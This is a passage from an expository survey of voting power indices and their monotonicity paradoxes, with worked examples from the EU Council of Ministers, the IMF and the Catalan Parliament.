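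There are now 33 winning coalitions, and each has at least one critical player. In 31 of them, players 1, 2 and 3 are all critical, so player 1 gets 1/3 of a point as before. When everybody votes yes, only players 1 and 3 are critical, and player 1's share rises to 1/2. In the new coalition without player 2, all seven members are critical, and player 1 gets 1/7. These last two shares average 9/28, which is less than 1/3, so player 1's index falls from 462/1386 to 461/1386.

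The Johnston index shows a bloc paradox in [20; 7, 6, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. If player 1 absorbs a player of weight 1, the game becomes [20; 8, 6, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and player 1's index falls from 0.33269 to 0.33261. The drop is tiny, but the axioms do not distinguish between small and large violations.

### Counting only minimal winning coalitions

The exchange argument fails for the Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices. If we replace j with a stronger player i in a minimal winning coalition, the new coalition still wins, but it may not be minimal, because i may bring enough votes to make another member unnecessary. Neither index counts coalitions that aren't minimal.

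In a committee with a quota of 7, the chair has five votes and the six other members have one each. A motion needs the chair and any two members to pass, so there are 15 minimal winning coalitions. Both indices give each ordinary member 1/9.

If two ordinary members merge, the game becomes [7; 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The bloc and the chair can win together, so a coalition that contains both of them and another member is not minimal. The bloc therefore belongs to only one minimal winning coalition, while each remaining ordinary member belongs to three. The bloc's Public Good Index is 1/20, against 3/20 for a member with one vote, and its Deegan–Packel index is 1/14, against 1/7. Both indices therefore violate local monotonicity. They also violate the bloc postulate, because each member of the bloc had 1/9 before the merger.

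The problem disappears if all minimal winning coalitions are the same size. Freixas and Kurz call such games uniform and prove that both indices satisfy dominance in them when dominance can compare every pair of players. The exchange argument works here because replacing j with i leaves the coalition's size unchanged, and a winning coalition of the smallest possible size is always minimal.

Felsenthal's index considers only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats them as equally likely and splits the prize equally within each. If a player in one of these coalitions is replaced by an outsider who dominates that player, the result is another winning coalition of the same size. The dominating player therefore belongs to at least as many of these coalitions as the other player, so the index satisfies dominance.

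It also satisfies the transfer postulate. If i receives votes from j, every coalition that starts to win contains i, and every coalition that stops winning contains j but not i.

- If the smallest size falls, all the smallest winning coalitions contain i, and i receives the largest share that any member of such a coalition could get.
- If the smallest size stays the same, the proportion of these coalitions that contain i cannot fall.
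- If the smallest size rises, none of the old smallest coalitions contained i, so i had nothing to lose.

The index achieves this by counting only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. In [8; 5, 4, 3, 2] these are {1,2} and {1,3}, so the four players get 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Player 4 gets nothing even though it is critical in {2,3,4}. If the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each, even though only player 1 has a veto. The index therefore fails the strict form of dominance, which Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston satisfy. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) extends the index to voters who have formed groups in advance, gives two axiomatic characterisations of the extended index, and applies it to the International Monetary Fund as it stood in March 2025.

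The Deegan–Packel index satisfies its own monotonicity property, which *Characterizations of the Deegan–Packel and Johnston power indices* (2007) uses to characterise it. If a player keeps all its minimal winning coalitions and perhaps gains others, its index multiplied by the total number of minimal winning coalitions cannot fall, because the multiplication cancels the index's division by that total.

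Models of strategic behaviour can also violate dominance. In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 bargaining model, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a prize and the others vote on the proposal. Montero (2014) shows in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting* that the equilibrium of this model does not respect dominance. The equilibrium can also give a positive share to a dummy, or nothing to a non-dummy player.

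### How often do violations occur?

A single counterexample is enough for a "no" in the table, so the table doesn't show how common violations are. *Detection of Paradoxes of Power Indices for Simple Games* (Freixas and Molinero, 2010) combines theory and computer experiments on weighted games to study how often the Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices violate the monotonicity, donation and bloc postulates. It omits Shapley–Shubik, which satisfies all three.

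Local monotonicity can be checked by hand in very small committees. There are 25 different weighted games with four players, including games with dummies and ignoring the order of the players. The Public Good Index violates local monotonicity in two of them, [3; 3, 2, 1, 1] and [2; 2, 1, 1, 1], and the Deegan–Packel index violates it in none. In both exceptions, player 1 can win alone, but the other players can also win without player 1, so a motion and its opposite could both pass.

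Most committees have rules that prevent this. Under such rules, the smallest games that violate local monotonicity have five players, and [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] is an example for both indices. However, this kind of count treats all possible games equally, while real committees may use some voting rules much more often than others.

### The Recursive Measure

The classical indices credit a voter only when it is critical, meaning that it could have changed the outcome by changing its own vote. If three voters decide by simple majority and all vote yes, none of them is critical, so none receives credit. Abizadeh and Vetta consider this too strict, because each voter contributed to a result that required two yes votes.

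Their Recursive Measure assigns each voter a score in every possible pattern of votes:

- The score is 1 if the voter is critical, meaning that a change in its vote would change the outcome.
- It is 0 if the voter is on the losing side.
- Otherwise, we list the patterns in which one fewer voter is on the winning side and the outcome is still the same. The score is the voter's average score over these patterns.

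The power of a voter is its average score over all 2ⁿ patterns.

If voters leave the winning side at random, one at a time, as long as the outcome does not change, a voter's score is the probability that it is still there when nobody else can leave. When all three voters say yes under simple majority, one leaves and two remain, so each has a score of 2/3. In the two-to-one votes, the members of the majority score 1 and the third voter scores 0. Averaging over the eight voting patterns gives each voter a power of 2/3, compared with an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/2.

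The process always ends at a minimal coalition, but the measure does not simply count such coalitions, as the Public Good Index does. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that the measure satisfies the dominance, donation and bloc postulates. It also satisfies a quarrel postulate, which requires that voters not gain power by refusing to vote together. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add an axiomatic characterisation and interpret the measure using a random walk like the one above.

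Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, in the Journal of Politics, also makes a political argument for the measure, that it explains why members of permanent minorities have less voting power than others even if every vote has the same formal weight. This argument needs information about how people actually vote, which the version in the table leaves out. Philosophers who have replied to Abizadeh agree that power depends partly on what would have happened if a voter had voted differently, but object that his measure makes this comparison in the wrong way. They also doubt that it explains what is wrong with being in a persistent minority. These objections concern the meaning of the measure and do not affect the proofs about monotonicity.

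### Players with a veto

A power index that satisfies all the criteria in the opening table may still give results that don't make sense for players with a veto. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) test three measures against five further requirements for such players. Each requirement has a mirror image for players who can pass a motion alone.

| Requirement | Absolute Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
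|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc made up only of players with a veto has no more power than its members had in total | no | yes | yes |
| The same, for any bloc that includes a player with a veto | no | no | yes |
| If all k members of a winning coalition have a veto, each has at least 1/k of a dictator's power | no | yes | yes |
| The same for any player with a veto in a winning coalition of k members, even if others in it have none | no | yes | yes |
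| A new player with a veto does not change the ratio of the other players' power | yes | no | yes |

All four Banzhaf failures occur when three voters must decide unanimously. Each voter has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4, which is less than a third of a dictator's index of 1. If all three merge, they become a dictator, and their total index rises from 3/4 to 1. Under the Recursive Measure, each voter has 5/12.

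The two Shapley–Shubik failures both occur in the glove game, [3; 2, 1, 1], where the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If player 1, who has a veto, merges with player 2, the bloc can decide alone and has an index of 1, while their separate indices added up to only 5/6. If a new player with a veto joins the original game instead, the indices of players 1 and 2 become 5/12 and 1/12, so player 1's index rises from four times player 2's to five times. The ratio of their Banzhaf indices stays at three to one.

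The Recursive Measure satisfies every requirement partly because of how Abizadeh and Vetta formulated the last one. In Felsenthal and Machover's original version, a new veto must preserve the ratio of the players' total power. The Recursive Measure fails that version in the glove game, where the ratio of player 1's power to player 2's rises from 40/17 (about 2.35) to 103/40 (about 2.58). Abizadeh and Vetta divide each player's power into a part from voting yes and a part from voting no, and require a new veto to preserve only the ratio of the yes parts. They argue that a veto over passing a motion makes yes votes less important relative to no votes, and that some players may depend on yes votes more than others do. The argument is reasonable, but critics who prefer the original version can still count the glove game as a failure.

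The measure also fails the blocker's share postulate of Felsenthal and Machover, which sets a minimum share of total power for a player with a veto. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that this postulate concerns how much an outsider would pay for the player's vote, and so does not apply to measures of influence.

### Should total power rise when winning becomes easier?

Ori Haimanko's total-power monotonicity, introduced in *Generalized Coleman-Shapley indices and total-power monotonicity* (2020), applies to the sum of all players' power, rather than to the power of one player or bloc as the criteria so far do. This sum must not fall when more coalitions can win and all the old ones still can. The idea is that the group as a whole is then better able to act.

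The absolute Banzhaf index violates this axiom. With three equal voters, the indices sum to 3/4 if a proposal needs all three votes, 3/2 if it needs two, and 3/4 again if it needs only one, because a voter can then change the outcome only when both others vote no. Any index whose values always sum to 1, such as Shapley–Shubik, satisfies the axiom trivially.

André Casajus and Frank Huettner's Coleman–Shapley index satisfies this criterion, although the voters' indices do not have a fixed sum. Suppose each voter takes part with probability one half, and those who take part join in random order. A voter's index is the probability that it is pivotal. One of the participants is pivotal exactly when the participants form a winning coalition, so the indices sum to the probability that this happens. For three equal voters, the sum is 1/8 with a quota of 3, 4/8 with a quota of 2 and 7/8 with a quota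 of 1.

Semivalues are indices that weight swings by coalition size, and they include Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf. Haimanko's theorem assumes the standard axioms for semivalues and shows that the ones satisfying total-power monotonicity are mixtures of generalised Coleman–Shapley indices, which combine random order with random participation. The weights in these mixtures don't depend on the players' names, so the mixtures also satisfy dominance and the transfer postulate.

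A fixed total is more restrictive when an axiom protects every participant at once. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) studies how to divide a music platform's subscription revenue among artists. One of its axioms implies that no artist receives less when a user's streams increase. Together with symmetry and the requirement to pay out exactly the available revenue, this axiom permits only equal shares. Suppose every user's streams increase until each user plays every artist equally often. No artist may lose at any step, and the total is fixed, so no artist can gain either. The shares are equal at the end by symmetry, so they were equal at the start. The global monotonicity axiom for voting avoids this result because it prevents only the player who gains weight from losing power.

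## Why can a voter gain power while losing weight?

Global monotonicity applies only when one player gains weight and nobody else does. Several weights often change at once, for example when an organisation reallocates its votes or admits new members. A player can then lose weight and gain power under any of the standard indices.

### Redistributing votes

Suppose three parties hold 55, 30 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Party 1 is a dictator, so the other two have no power. If the shares change to 45, 45 and 10 per cent, any two parties can win together. Party 3 has lost a third of its votes, but its Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices both rise from 0 to 1/3. This is the paradox of redistribution, which Fischer and Schotter (1978) analysed in detail in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*.

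The change is equivalent to two transfers. First, party 3 gives 5 points to party 2, which makes the shares 55, 35 and 10. Party 1 is still a dictator, so party 3 gains no power from this transfer, as the transfer postulate requires. Party 1 then gives 10 points to party 2 and loses its majority. All of party 3's new power comes from this second transfer, between the other two parties.

Fischer and Schotter proved that the paradox can arise from any distribution of votes if there are enough voters. Some redistribution under the same quota will then give a voter less weight but more power. Six or more voters are enough for the normalised Banzhaf index, and seven or more for Shapley–Shubik. Under simple majority, four are enough for both indices.

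For simple majority, the proof starts with the weakest of four or more voters, whose index is at most 1/4 because the indices sum to 1. Suppose this voter's weight falls to any smaller positive amount, two other voters split almost all the remaining votes equally, and everyone else together has less than this voter's new weight. Any two of these three voters can then win together, so the index of the voter who lost weight rises to 1/3.

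For higher quotas, the proof gives one voter slightly too few votes to win alone. In Fischer and Schotter's example, a motion needs more than 70 per cent of the votes. The three largest of the eight voters hold 69.25, 29.25 and 1 per cent, and the other five hold 0.1 per cent each. The largest voter can win with either of the next two, so the voter with 1 per cent has as much power as the voter with 29.25. Each of these two has a normalised Banzhaf index of 1/5 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6. The weakest of six voters cannot start with a Banzhaf index above 1/6, and the weakest of seven cannot start with a Shapley–Shubik index above 1/7, which explains the two thresholds.

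The thresholds depend on the two indices' values in a single construction and do not measure how often the paradox occurs. Holler and Napel nonetheless take the lower threshold as evidence that it occurs more often under the Banzhaf index.

Both proofs rely on the indices summing to 1, so they do not cover the absolute Banzhaf index, but the result extends to it under simple majority. If the weakest voter has a swing at some coalition, any other voter could also make that coalition win by joining. So no coalition at which the weakest voter has a swing can contain another. With four voters, the weakest can have a swing at no more than 3 of the 8 coalitions of the others, and this maximum proportion is no higher in larger committees. The weakest voter's absolute index is therefore at most 3/8, and the redistribution above raises it to 1/2.

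In some committees of three, no voter can gain power by losing weight. This is true, for example, when the shares are 55, 23 and 22 per cent and a motion needs more than 70 per cent. The reverse paradox, in which a voter gains weight but loses power, can also be avoided. If each of n voters has a veto, each has an index of 1/n. A voter who gains weight keeps its veto, and Fischer and Schotter show that a voter with a veto always has an index of at least 1/n, so its power cannot fall.

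These theorems concern what is possible, so Fischer and Schotter also ran simulations to see how often the paradox occurs. In each trial, they drew two independent sets of weights at random and checked whether any voter had less weight but more power in the second. With three voters and simple majority, this happened in 617 of 10,000 trials, close to the exact probability of 1/16. With six voters, it happened in about 30 per cent of trials. Most real reforms change weights far less than a random redraw does, so the paradox is probably rarer in practice.

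Fischer and Schotter cite a study of a vote reallocation at the International Monetary Fund in which 38 countries lost weight but gained power on the normalised Banzhaf index. The required majority also rose from 80 to 85 per cent, so the change in weights may not explain all of these gains.

Sometimes the apparent gain comes only from rescaling. In another of their examples, a motion needs more than 60 per cent of the votes, and the shares of four voters change from (37.8, 20.2, 25.4, 16.6) to (27.9, 18.7, 7.1, 46.4). Voter 2 loses weight, but its normalised Banzhaf index rises from 1/6 to 1/5. It has two swings before and after the change, so the index rises only because the total number of swings falls from 12 to 10. Its Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/6.

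### Does gaining weight ever guarantee not losing power?

Holler and Napel repeat Holler's 1998 claim that no existing measure guarantees that a player's power will not fall when its weight rises. The claim is correct and does not contradict Turnovec's proof that the Shapley–Shubik index is globally monotonic, because Holler's claim allows other players' weights to rise too, which Turnovec's axiom rules out.

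If we reverse the three-party example, party 3 gains 5 points but loses all its power, because party 1 gains 10 and becomes a dictator. Any index that gives some power to three equal players and none to a dummy must show this loss.

Holler and Napel conclude from the paradox that power is a social concept that depends on other people's resources as well as one's own. They are right, but this does not explain why a player should lose power when it alone gains weight. Under both the Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index, a player can lose power because others gain weight, but of the two, only the normalised Banzhaf index also allows a player to lose power when it alone gains weight.

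### Luxembourg and the paradox of new members

Brams and Affuso (1976) showed in *Power and size* that an existing member can gain power when new members join. They called this the paradox of new members and found real cases in the US Electoral College and the Council of Ministers of the European Community.

In 1958 the Council's rule for qualified majority voting was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], and Luxembourg had the single vote. All the other weights were even, so the other members' votes for a motion always had an even total. If that total was 12 or more, the motion passed without Luxembourg, and if it was 10 or less, Luxembourg could raise it to at most 11. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, although a quota of 11 would have given it six swings, as many as Belgium.

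The United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the rule became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg now had two votes, but its share of the total fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. It had a swing whenever the other members' yes votes totalled exactly 40. This could happen in five ways, because either the four largest members all voted yes, or three of them did so with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's absolute Banzhaf index rose from 0 to 5/256, its normalised index from 0 to 5/317, and its Shapley–Shubik index from 0 to 1/105.

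Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate both Banzhaf indices for the Council's first five periods:

| Period beginning | Luxembourg's votes | Share of all votes | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 3.4% | 0.0195 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 3.2% | 0.0508 | 0.041 |
| 1986 | 2 of 76 | 2.6% | 0.0195 | 0.018 |
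| 1995 | 2 of 87 | 2.3% | 0.0229 | 0.023 |

Luxembourg's share of the votes fell at every enlargement, but its power rose at three of the four. The 1981 enlargement is a cleaner example than the 1973 one because the existing members kept their votes. Greece joined with 5 votes, and the quota rose from 41 to 45. Luxembourg then had as much power as Denmark and Ireland, which had 3 votes each. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to "blunders in allocating weights".

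Newcomers can also increase an existing member's power when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose neither a group S in a committee nor everyone outside S can pass a motion, so the committee can deadlock. Then a newcomer whose support allows S to pass motions joins, and nothing else changes. Each member of S keeps its old swings and gains another, because S and the newcomer cannot win without every member of S. The absolute Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices of each member of S therefore rise.

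Felsenthal and Machover made a similar point in 1995 with an example that Holler and Napel discuss. In [51; 30, 30, 30, 10], player 4 is a dummy. A fifth player then joins with half of all the votes, and the rule becomes [51; 15, 15, 15, 5, 50]. Player 4 now has half its former share of the votes but can win with the newcomer. Felsenthal and Machover argue that any reasonable index of relative power must show a gain for player 4.

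The effect also occurs outside power indices. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, finds that a standard model of bargaining under majority rule predicts it in equilibrium.

### Can two voters gain by quarrelling?

Two voters should not gain power by refusing to cooperate with each other. In early work, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour found that some indices assign such voters more power, which became known as the paradox of quarrelling members.

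The original version assumed that every coalition containing both quarrelling voters loses. Suppose players 2 and 3 quarrel in the glove game, [3; 2, 1, 1]. The coalitions {1,2} and {1,3} still win, but {1,2,3} now loses. Players 2 and 3 still have one swing each, but player 1's swings fall from three to two, so the normalised Banzhaf index of each quarrelling player rises from 1/5 to 1/4.

This change does not produce an ordinary voting rule, because players 1 and 2 can pass a motion together, but it fails if player 3 also supports it. Laruelle and Valenciano note that Felsenthal and Machover raised this problem in 1995. Laruelle and Valenciano's own version, which counts one quarrelling voter as always opposing the other, can have the same defect. In the glove game, if player 1 always counts as opposing player 2, a motion passes with player 3's support alone but fails if player 2 supports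 it too.

Abizadeh and Vetta argue that such comparisons cannot fairly test an index, because a strange result may be due to the strange game rather than the index. They also object to a later version by Felsenthal and Machover that covers only quarrels between yes voters, because such a quarrel could reduce a voter's power to pass motions but increase its power to block them.

Their repaired postulate changes the game as follows:

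- If both quarrelling voters vote yes, the motion passes only if it would have passed with just one of them in favour.
- If both vote no, the motion fails only if it would have failed with just one of them against.
- If they vote on opposite sides, the outcome is the same as before.

Abizadeh and Vetta prove that extra support can never defeat a motion in the new game. The postulate then requires that neither voter gain power from the quarrel. In the glove game, players 2 and 3 could block player 1 before the quarrel by both voting no. Neither could block player 1 alone, so after the quarrel they cannot do it together. Player 1 becomes a dictator, and the indices of the other two fall to zero.

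Like the Recursive Measure, the Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices satisfy this postulate. After a quarrel between i and j, player i has a swing only where a group would win with i alone but lose with j alone. Player i already had all these swings before the quarrel, so an index that adds up weighted swings cannot rise.

### Surprises about voting or faults in an index?

Felsenthal and Machover (1995) argue that most of the known paradoxes are "paradoxical only in a weak sense, if at all". They count only violations of local monotonicity, the donation paradox and the bloc paradox as serious objections to an index. Brams and Affuso did not regard their own paradox as a fault either. In a passage quoted by Holler and Napel, they call it "a limitation in our thinking and models, not an aberration in the phenomenon".

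Laruelle and Valenciano go further and doubt that any of these effects should be called paradoxes. Their measure of decisiveness depends on how people vote as well as on the voting rule. A quarrel between voters changes how they vote, but the traditional model has to represent it as a change in the rule.

A quarrel can also leave the voting rule unchanged, if one voter starts to vote against another every time. Such a quarrel can make the opposed voter more decisive. Suppose three voters decide by simple majority and always agree. Nobody is ever decisive, because every vote is unanimous. If voter 2 starts to oppose voter 1 every time, voters 1 and 3 win by two votes to one, and voter 1 is always decisive. But voter 1 was always on the winning side before the quarrel too, so it is no more successful than before. Laruelle and Valenciano show that this kind of quarrel can never increase the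 opposed voter's probability of success.

They find only one postulate that separates the main measures of decisiveness. It concerns motions that need the approval of two chambers, and requires that adding the second chamber not change the ranking of two members of the first. If the chambers vote independently, a member's probability of being decisive in the whole system is the probability of being decisive in its own chamber multiplied by the probability that the other chamber approves. The second factor is the same for all members of a chamber, so the ranking cannot change. The absolute Banzhaf index therefore satisfies the postulate. The Shapley–Shubik index can violate it, because its probabilistic interpretation does not treat the chambers' votes as independent.

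Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that researchers should decide what they want to measure before they impose postulates on it. This is a good response to the paradoxes of redistribution, new members and quarrelling, which can all be explained simply by looking at who can change the outcome. It is less persuasive as a general case against postulates, because the donation and bloc postulates rule out the Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices, which Laruelle and Valenciano note are not probabilities of being decisive.

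## Is an index that violates local monotonicity defective?

The Deegan–Packel index and the Public Good Index can both give a heavier player less power than a lighter one in the same game. Felsenthal and Machover, who explain away most of the paradoxes of voting power, consider this one a fault in an index. Holler, who devised the Public Good Index, and Napel think the violation can reveal something about the game.

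### The case against such an index

Felsenthal and Machover study a priori power, the power players have before we know anything about them as individuals. They call a measure of it "pathological" if it violates local monotonicity. If player i is at least as heavy as player j, i can make any coalition win that j can, so i cannot be less able to affect the result. Braham and Steffen (2002) report in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* that Felsenthal and Machover find the case for dominance "so strong that it hardly needs spelling out".

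Braham and Steffen illustrate this position with a comparison from Brian Barry. If a thermometer does not show a higher temperature in a flame, we conclude that it is broken, not that we have learned something surprising about heat.

Machover applies two tests to an index. The index must express a coherent idea of power, and its mathematical behaviour must fit that idea. If the idea behind the Public Good Index were compelling, he would accept that our intuition about weights was wrong and try to explain why. But he thinks the index fails both tests.

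The first test depends on his distinction between influence over the outcome and an expected share of a prize. Influence does not require bargaining, so the notion makes sense even with a secret ballot. To share a prize, players must agree in advance how to divide it and be able to see who kept the agreement, and they can't see this if the ballot is secret.

Holler's argument for his index mixes the two notions. He treats the result of a vote as a public good, but reserves it for the members of a minimal winning coalition to keep out free riders. Machover objects that if others can enjoy the good without reducing the members' own enjoyment, the members have no reason to exclude anyone and nothing to bargain about. He finds Deegan and Packel's argument more plausible at first sight, because their winners divide a fixed prize and an unnecessary partner would reduce everyone else's share. But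 he doubts that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely, since one may consist of a few large players and another of many small ones.

Holler and Napel reply that each minimal winning coalition stands for a different public good, and that the index credits the players needed to provide that good. This explains why the index leaves out unnecessary members, but it does not answer another of Machover's objections. In [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], the coalition {1,2,3} contains two minimal winning coalitions, {1,2} and {1,3}. If all three players vote yes, the theory does not determine which of the two goods they provide.

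### The case for allowing violations

Holler and Napel ask whether local monotonicity is part of what power means or a property that the distribution of power has in some games and not in others. They favour the second view. An index that ranks players by weight in every game has its own defect. It cannot help the designer of a committee find out whether a proposed rule gives larger members at least as much power as smaller ones, because the answer is always yes.

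This argument works only if the violations an index shows are real, so we need a reason other than the index itself to think the heavier player is weaker. Deegan and Packel, and later Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, argued that size can be a liability when players form minimal winning coalitions. Brams and Fishburn also cited empirical examples.

*Pathology or Revelation?* (Holler 2011) explains the idea with the game [51; 45, 20, 20, 15]. Suppose players 2 and 3 agree to work together and need a partner. If player 4 joins them, all three are critical. If player 1 joins them, neither player 2 nor player 3 is critical, because player 1 could win with just one of them. Players 2 and 3 may therefore prefer the smaller partner. However, player 1 can win with any one of the others, and both the Public Good Index and the Deegan–Packel index give it the most power in this game. The example shows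 why one coalition might not want a large player, but it doesn't show why that player should have less power overall.

A heavier player might also be able to avoid the disadvantage by not using all its votes. In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], player 2 has 20 votes and a Public Good Index of 2/15. If it could commit to using only 15 votes, its index would rise to 2/11. Braham and Steffen cite experiments by the political scientist William Riker on this strategy, known as shaving. Holler and Napel consider the objection misleading because none of the established indices assumes that players rationally pursue particular preferences. This reply defends the formula but weakens the argument for it, because players who exclude unnecessary partners are already acting strategically.

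In a 1978 study of the Finnish Parliament, Holler wrote that the violation "causes doubt" about the index, and he preferred one of the Banzhaf type. He now suggests that a violation can indicate a badly designed voting rule, in which a group and everyone outside it can both pass motions, or neither can. The five-player game above is an example, because {1,3} and {2,4,5} have 50 votes each and neither can pass a motion.

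Holler conjectures that violations do not occur under other rules if there are fewer than six players, and leaves open whether this is also true of larger committees. Braham and Steffen's six-player game [51; 30, 26, 16, 12, 9, 7] is a counterexample for larger committees. The votes cannot split 50–50, so whenever the players divide into two groups, exactly one group wins. Player 3 belongs to five minimal winning coalitions and player 2 to only four, so their Public Good indices are 5/24 and 4/24. A violation is therefore not a reliable sign of this kind of design fault.

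The ranking can also depend on how we describe a decision. In a case that Holler takes from Braham and van Hees, person 1 can pollute a lake alone, while four other people can pollute it only if at least three of them act together. The Public Good Index nevertheless assigns person 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. If we ask instead who can keep the lake clean, the smallest sufficient groups consist of person 1 and two others. Person 1 then gets 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. The normalised Banzhaf index gives person 1 11/23 and each of the others 3/23 in both versions.

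Holler concludes that a violation may mean we have asked the wrong question, and that the index may be more useful as a warning than as a measure. This concedes much to his critics. Anyone whose action decides whether the lake stays clean also decides whether it becomes polluted, so a measure of influence should assign that person the same value in both cases.

### Why not simply use the weights?

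Holler and Napel ask why we shouldn't measure power by voting weights if monotonicity is the standard. One game can have many sets of weights, but they suggest that we could use the smallest whole numbers that represent it.

Local monotonicity is only a minimum requirement for a power index. In [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], player 1 has three times as many votes as each of the others, and these are the smallest whole-number weights that represent the game. But player 1 is critical in 14 coalitions and each of the others in only two, so its Banzhaf index is seven times theirs. The weights and the Banzhaf index both rank the players correctly, but only the Banzhaf index shows how often each player can change the result.

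Holler and Napel also point out that a committee could make power exactly proportional to weight by choosing a dictator at random, with each player's chance equal to its share of the votes. They offer this as an example of how much a committee might have to sacrifice for monotonicity. But exact proportionality is a much stronger requirement than local monotonicity, which the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices satisfy under every voting rule without any randomness.

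### Players who differ in more than weight

Braham and Steffen think both sides make the mistake of treating votes as a player's only resource. A well-equipped army's loss to poorly armed guerrillas does not show that military resources are useless, because knowledge of the terrain is also a resource. Similarly, a voter's position in an organisation can strengthen or weaken the effect of its votes.

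Their example is a bank in which large loans need the consent of both the lending and risk-management departments. Colleagues in the same department have similar incentives and tend to vote alike, while the two departments tend to disagree. Braham and Steffen represent this with a model by Philip Straffin. For each motion, a number t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Members of one group then vote yes with probability t, and members of the opposing group with probability 1 − t. A player's power is its probability of being decisive.

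The table applies this to the six-player game [51; 30, 26, 16, 12, 9, 7]. In the last column, player 1 votes independently, players 2, 3 and 4 form one group, and players 5 and 6 form the opposing group.

| Player | Votes | Power if everyone votes independently | Power with two opposing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
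| 5 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Player 2 now has more power than player 1, because players 2, 3 and 4 have 54 votes between them and often vote together. The probability that they alone vote yes rises from 1/64 to 1/12, and player 1 is never critical when all three vote yes.

Even players with equal weights can have different amounts of power when some tend to oppose others. Suppose five members have one vote each and decide by simple majority. If two of them tend to oppose another two and the fifth is neutral, the neutral member is decisive with probability 8/15 and each of the others with probability 5/12.

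Braham and Steffen believe that power would be monotonic if we could measure all of a player's resources together. They do not provide such a measure, and they acknowledge the objection that their broader principle may be empty. They reply that economists face a similar problem when they assume that people always choose what they prefer. An apparent exception then becomes a reason to look for something the analysis has missed. This is useful advice for research, but until someone can measure resources without first knowing who has power, no evidence could refute the principle.

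### Alliances in the Catalan Parliament

In the Catalan Parliament of 1995–99, five parties had 60, 34, 17, 13 and 11 seats, and a majority required 68. Party 1 could win with any other party, and the other four could win together, so the winning coalitions were the same as in [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues consider what happens if parties 2, 4 and 5 form an alliance whose members join a coalition together or not at all.

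The alliance has 58 seats, so any two of party 1, party 3 and the alliance have a majority. The Owen index, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, extends the Shapley–Shubik index to voting with alliances. The alliances arrive in random order, and the members of each alliance arrive one after another, also in random order. An unallied party is treated as an alliance of one.

Party 1, party 3 and the alliance of parties 2, 4 and 5 are each pivotal with probability 1/3. If the alliance arrives just after party 1, its first member to arrive is pivotal. If it arrives just after party 3, all three members are needed and the last one is pivotal. Each member is as likely as the others to arrive first or last, so each has an index of 1/9.

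| Index | Party 1 (60 seats) | Party 2 (34) | Party 3 (17) | Party 4 (13) | Party 5 (11) | Total for parties 2, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, without the alliance | 6/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Owen | 3/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | 3/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 4/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

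Party 3 has half as many seats as party 2 but three times its Owen index. This is reasonable, because party 2 must share its alliance's power with two partners, while party 3 has no partners. The last two indices in the table also violate local monotonicity. Both apply Banzhaf's method between alliances. Within an alliance, the symmetric coalitional index uses Shapley and Shubik's method, and the Banzhaf–Owen index uses Banzhaf's.

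Alonso-Meijide and colleagues replace local monotonicity with two axioms:

- Within unions, a member of an alliance has at least as much power as any lighter or equally heavy member of the same alliance.
- Between unions, an alliance with at least as much total weight as another has at least as much total power.

All three alliance indices satisfy the first axiom. The Banzhaf–Owen index violates the second because it gives the alliance, which has 58 seats, a total of 3/8, but gives party 3, which has 17 seats, 4/8. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues think that every index of this kind should satisfy the first axiom but are less sure about the second. An alliance with fewer members may have more influence because it has fewer internal divisions.

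The three indices also satisfy the ordinary global axiom as long as the alliances stay the same. So a party never loses power when it alone gains seats, although it may still have less power than a smaller party. Turnovec's proof that global monotonicity implies local monotonicity does not apply here, because two players with the same weight but different alliances are not interchangeable.

### Limits on who can work together

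Ideology can also restrict coalitions. *Monotonicity of Power in Weighted Voting Games with Restricted Communication* (Napel, Nohn and Alonso-Meijide, 2012) represents such limits by links between players. A coalition can act only if its members are connected, directly or through other members.

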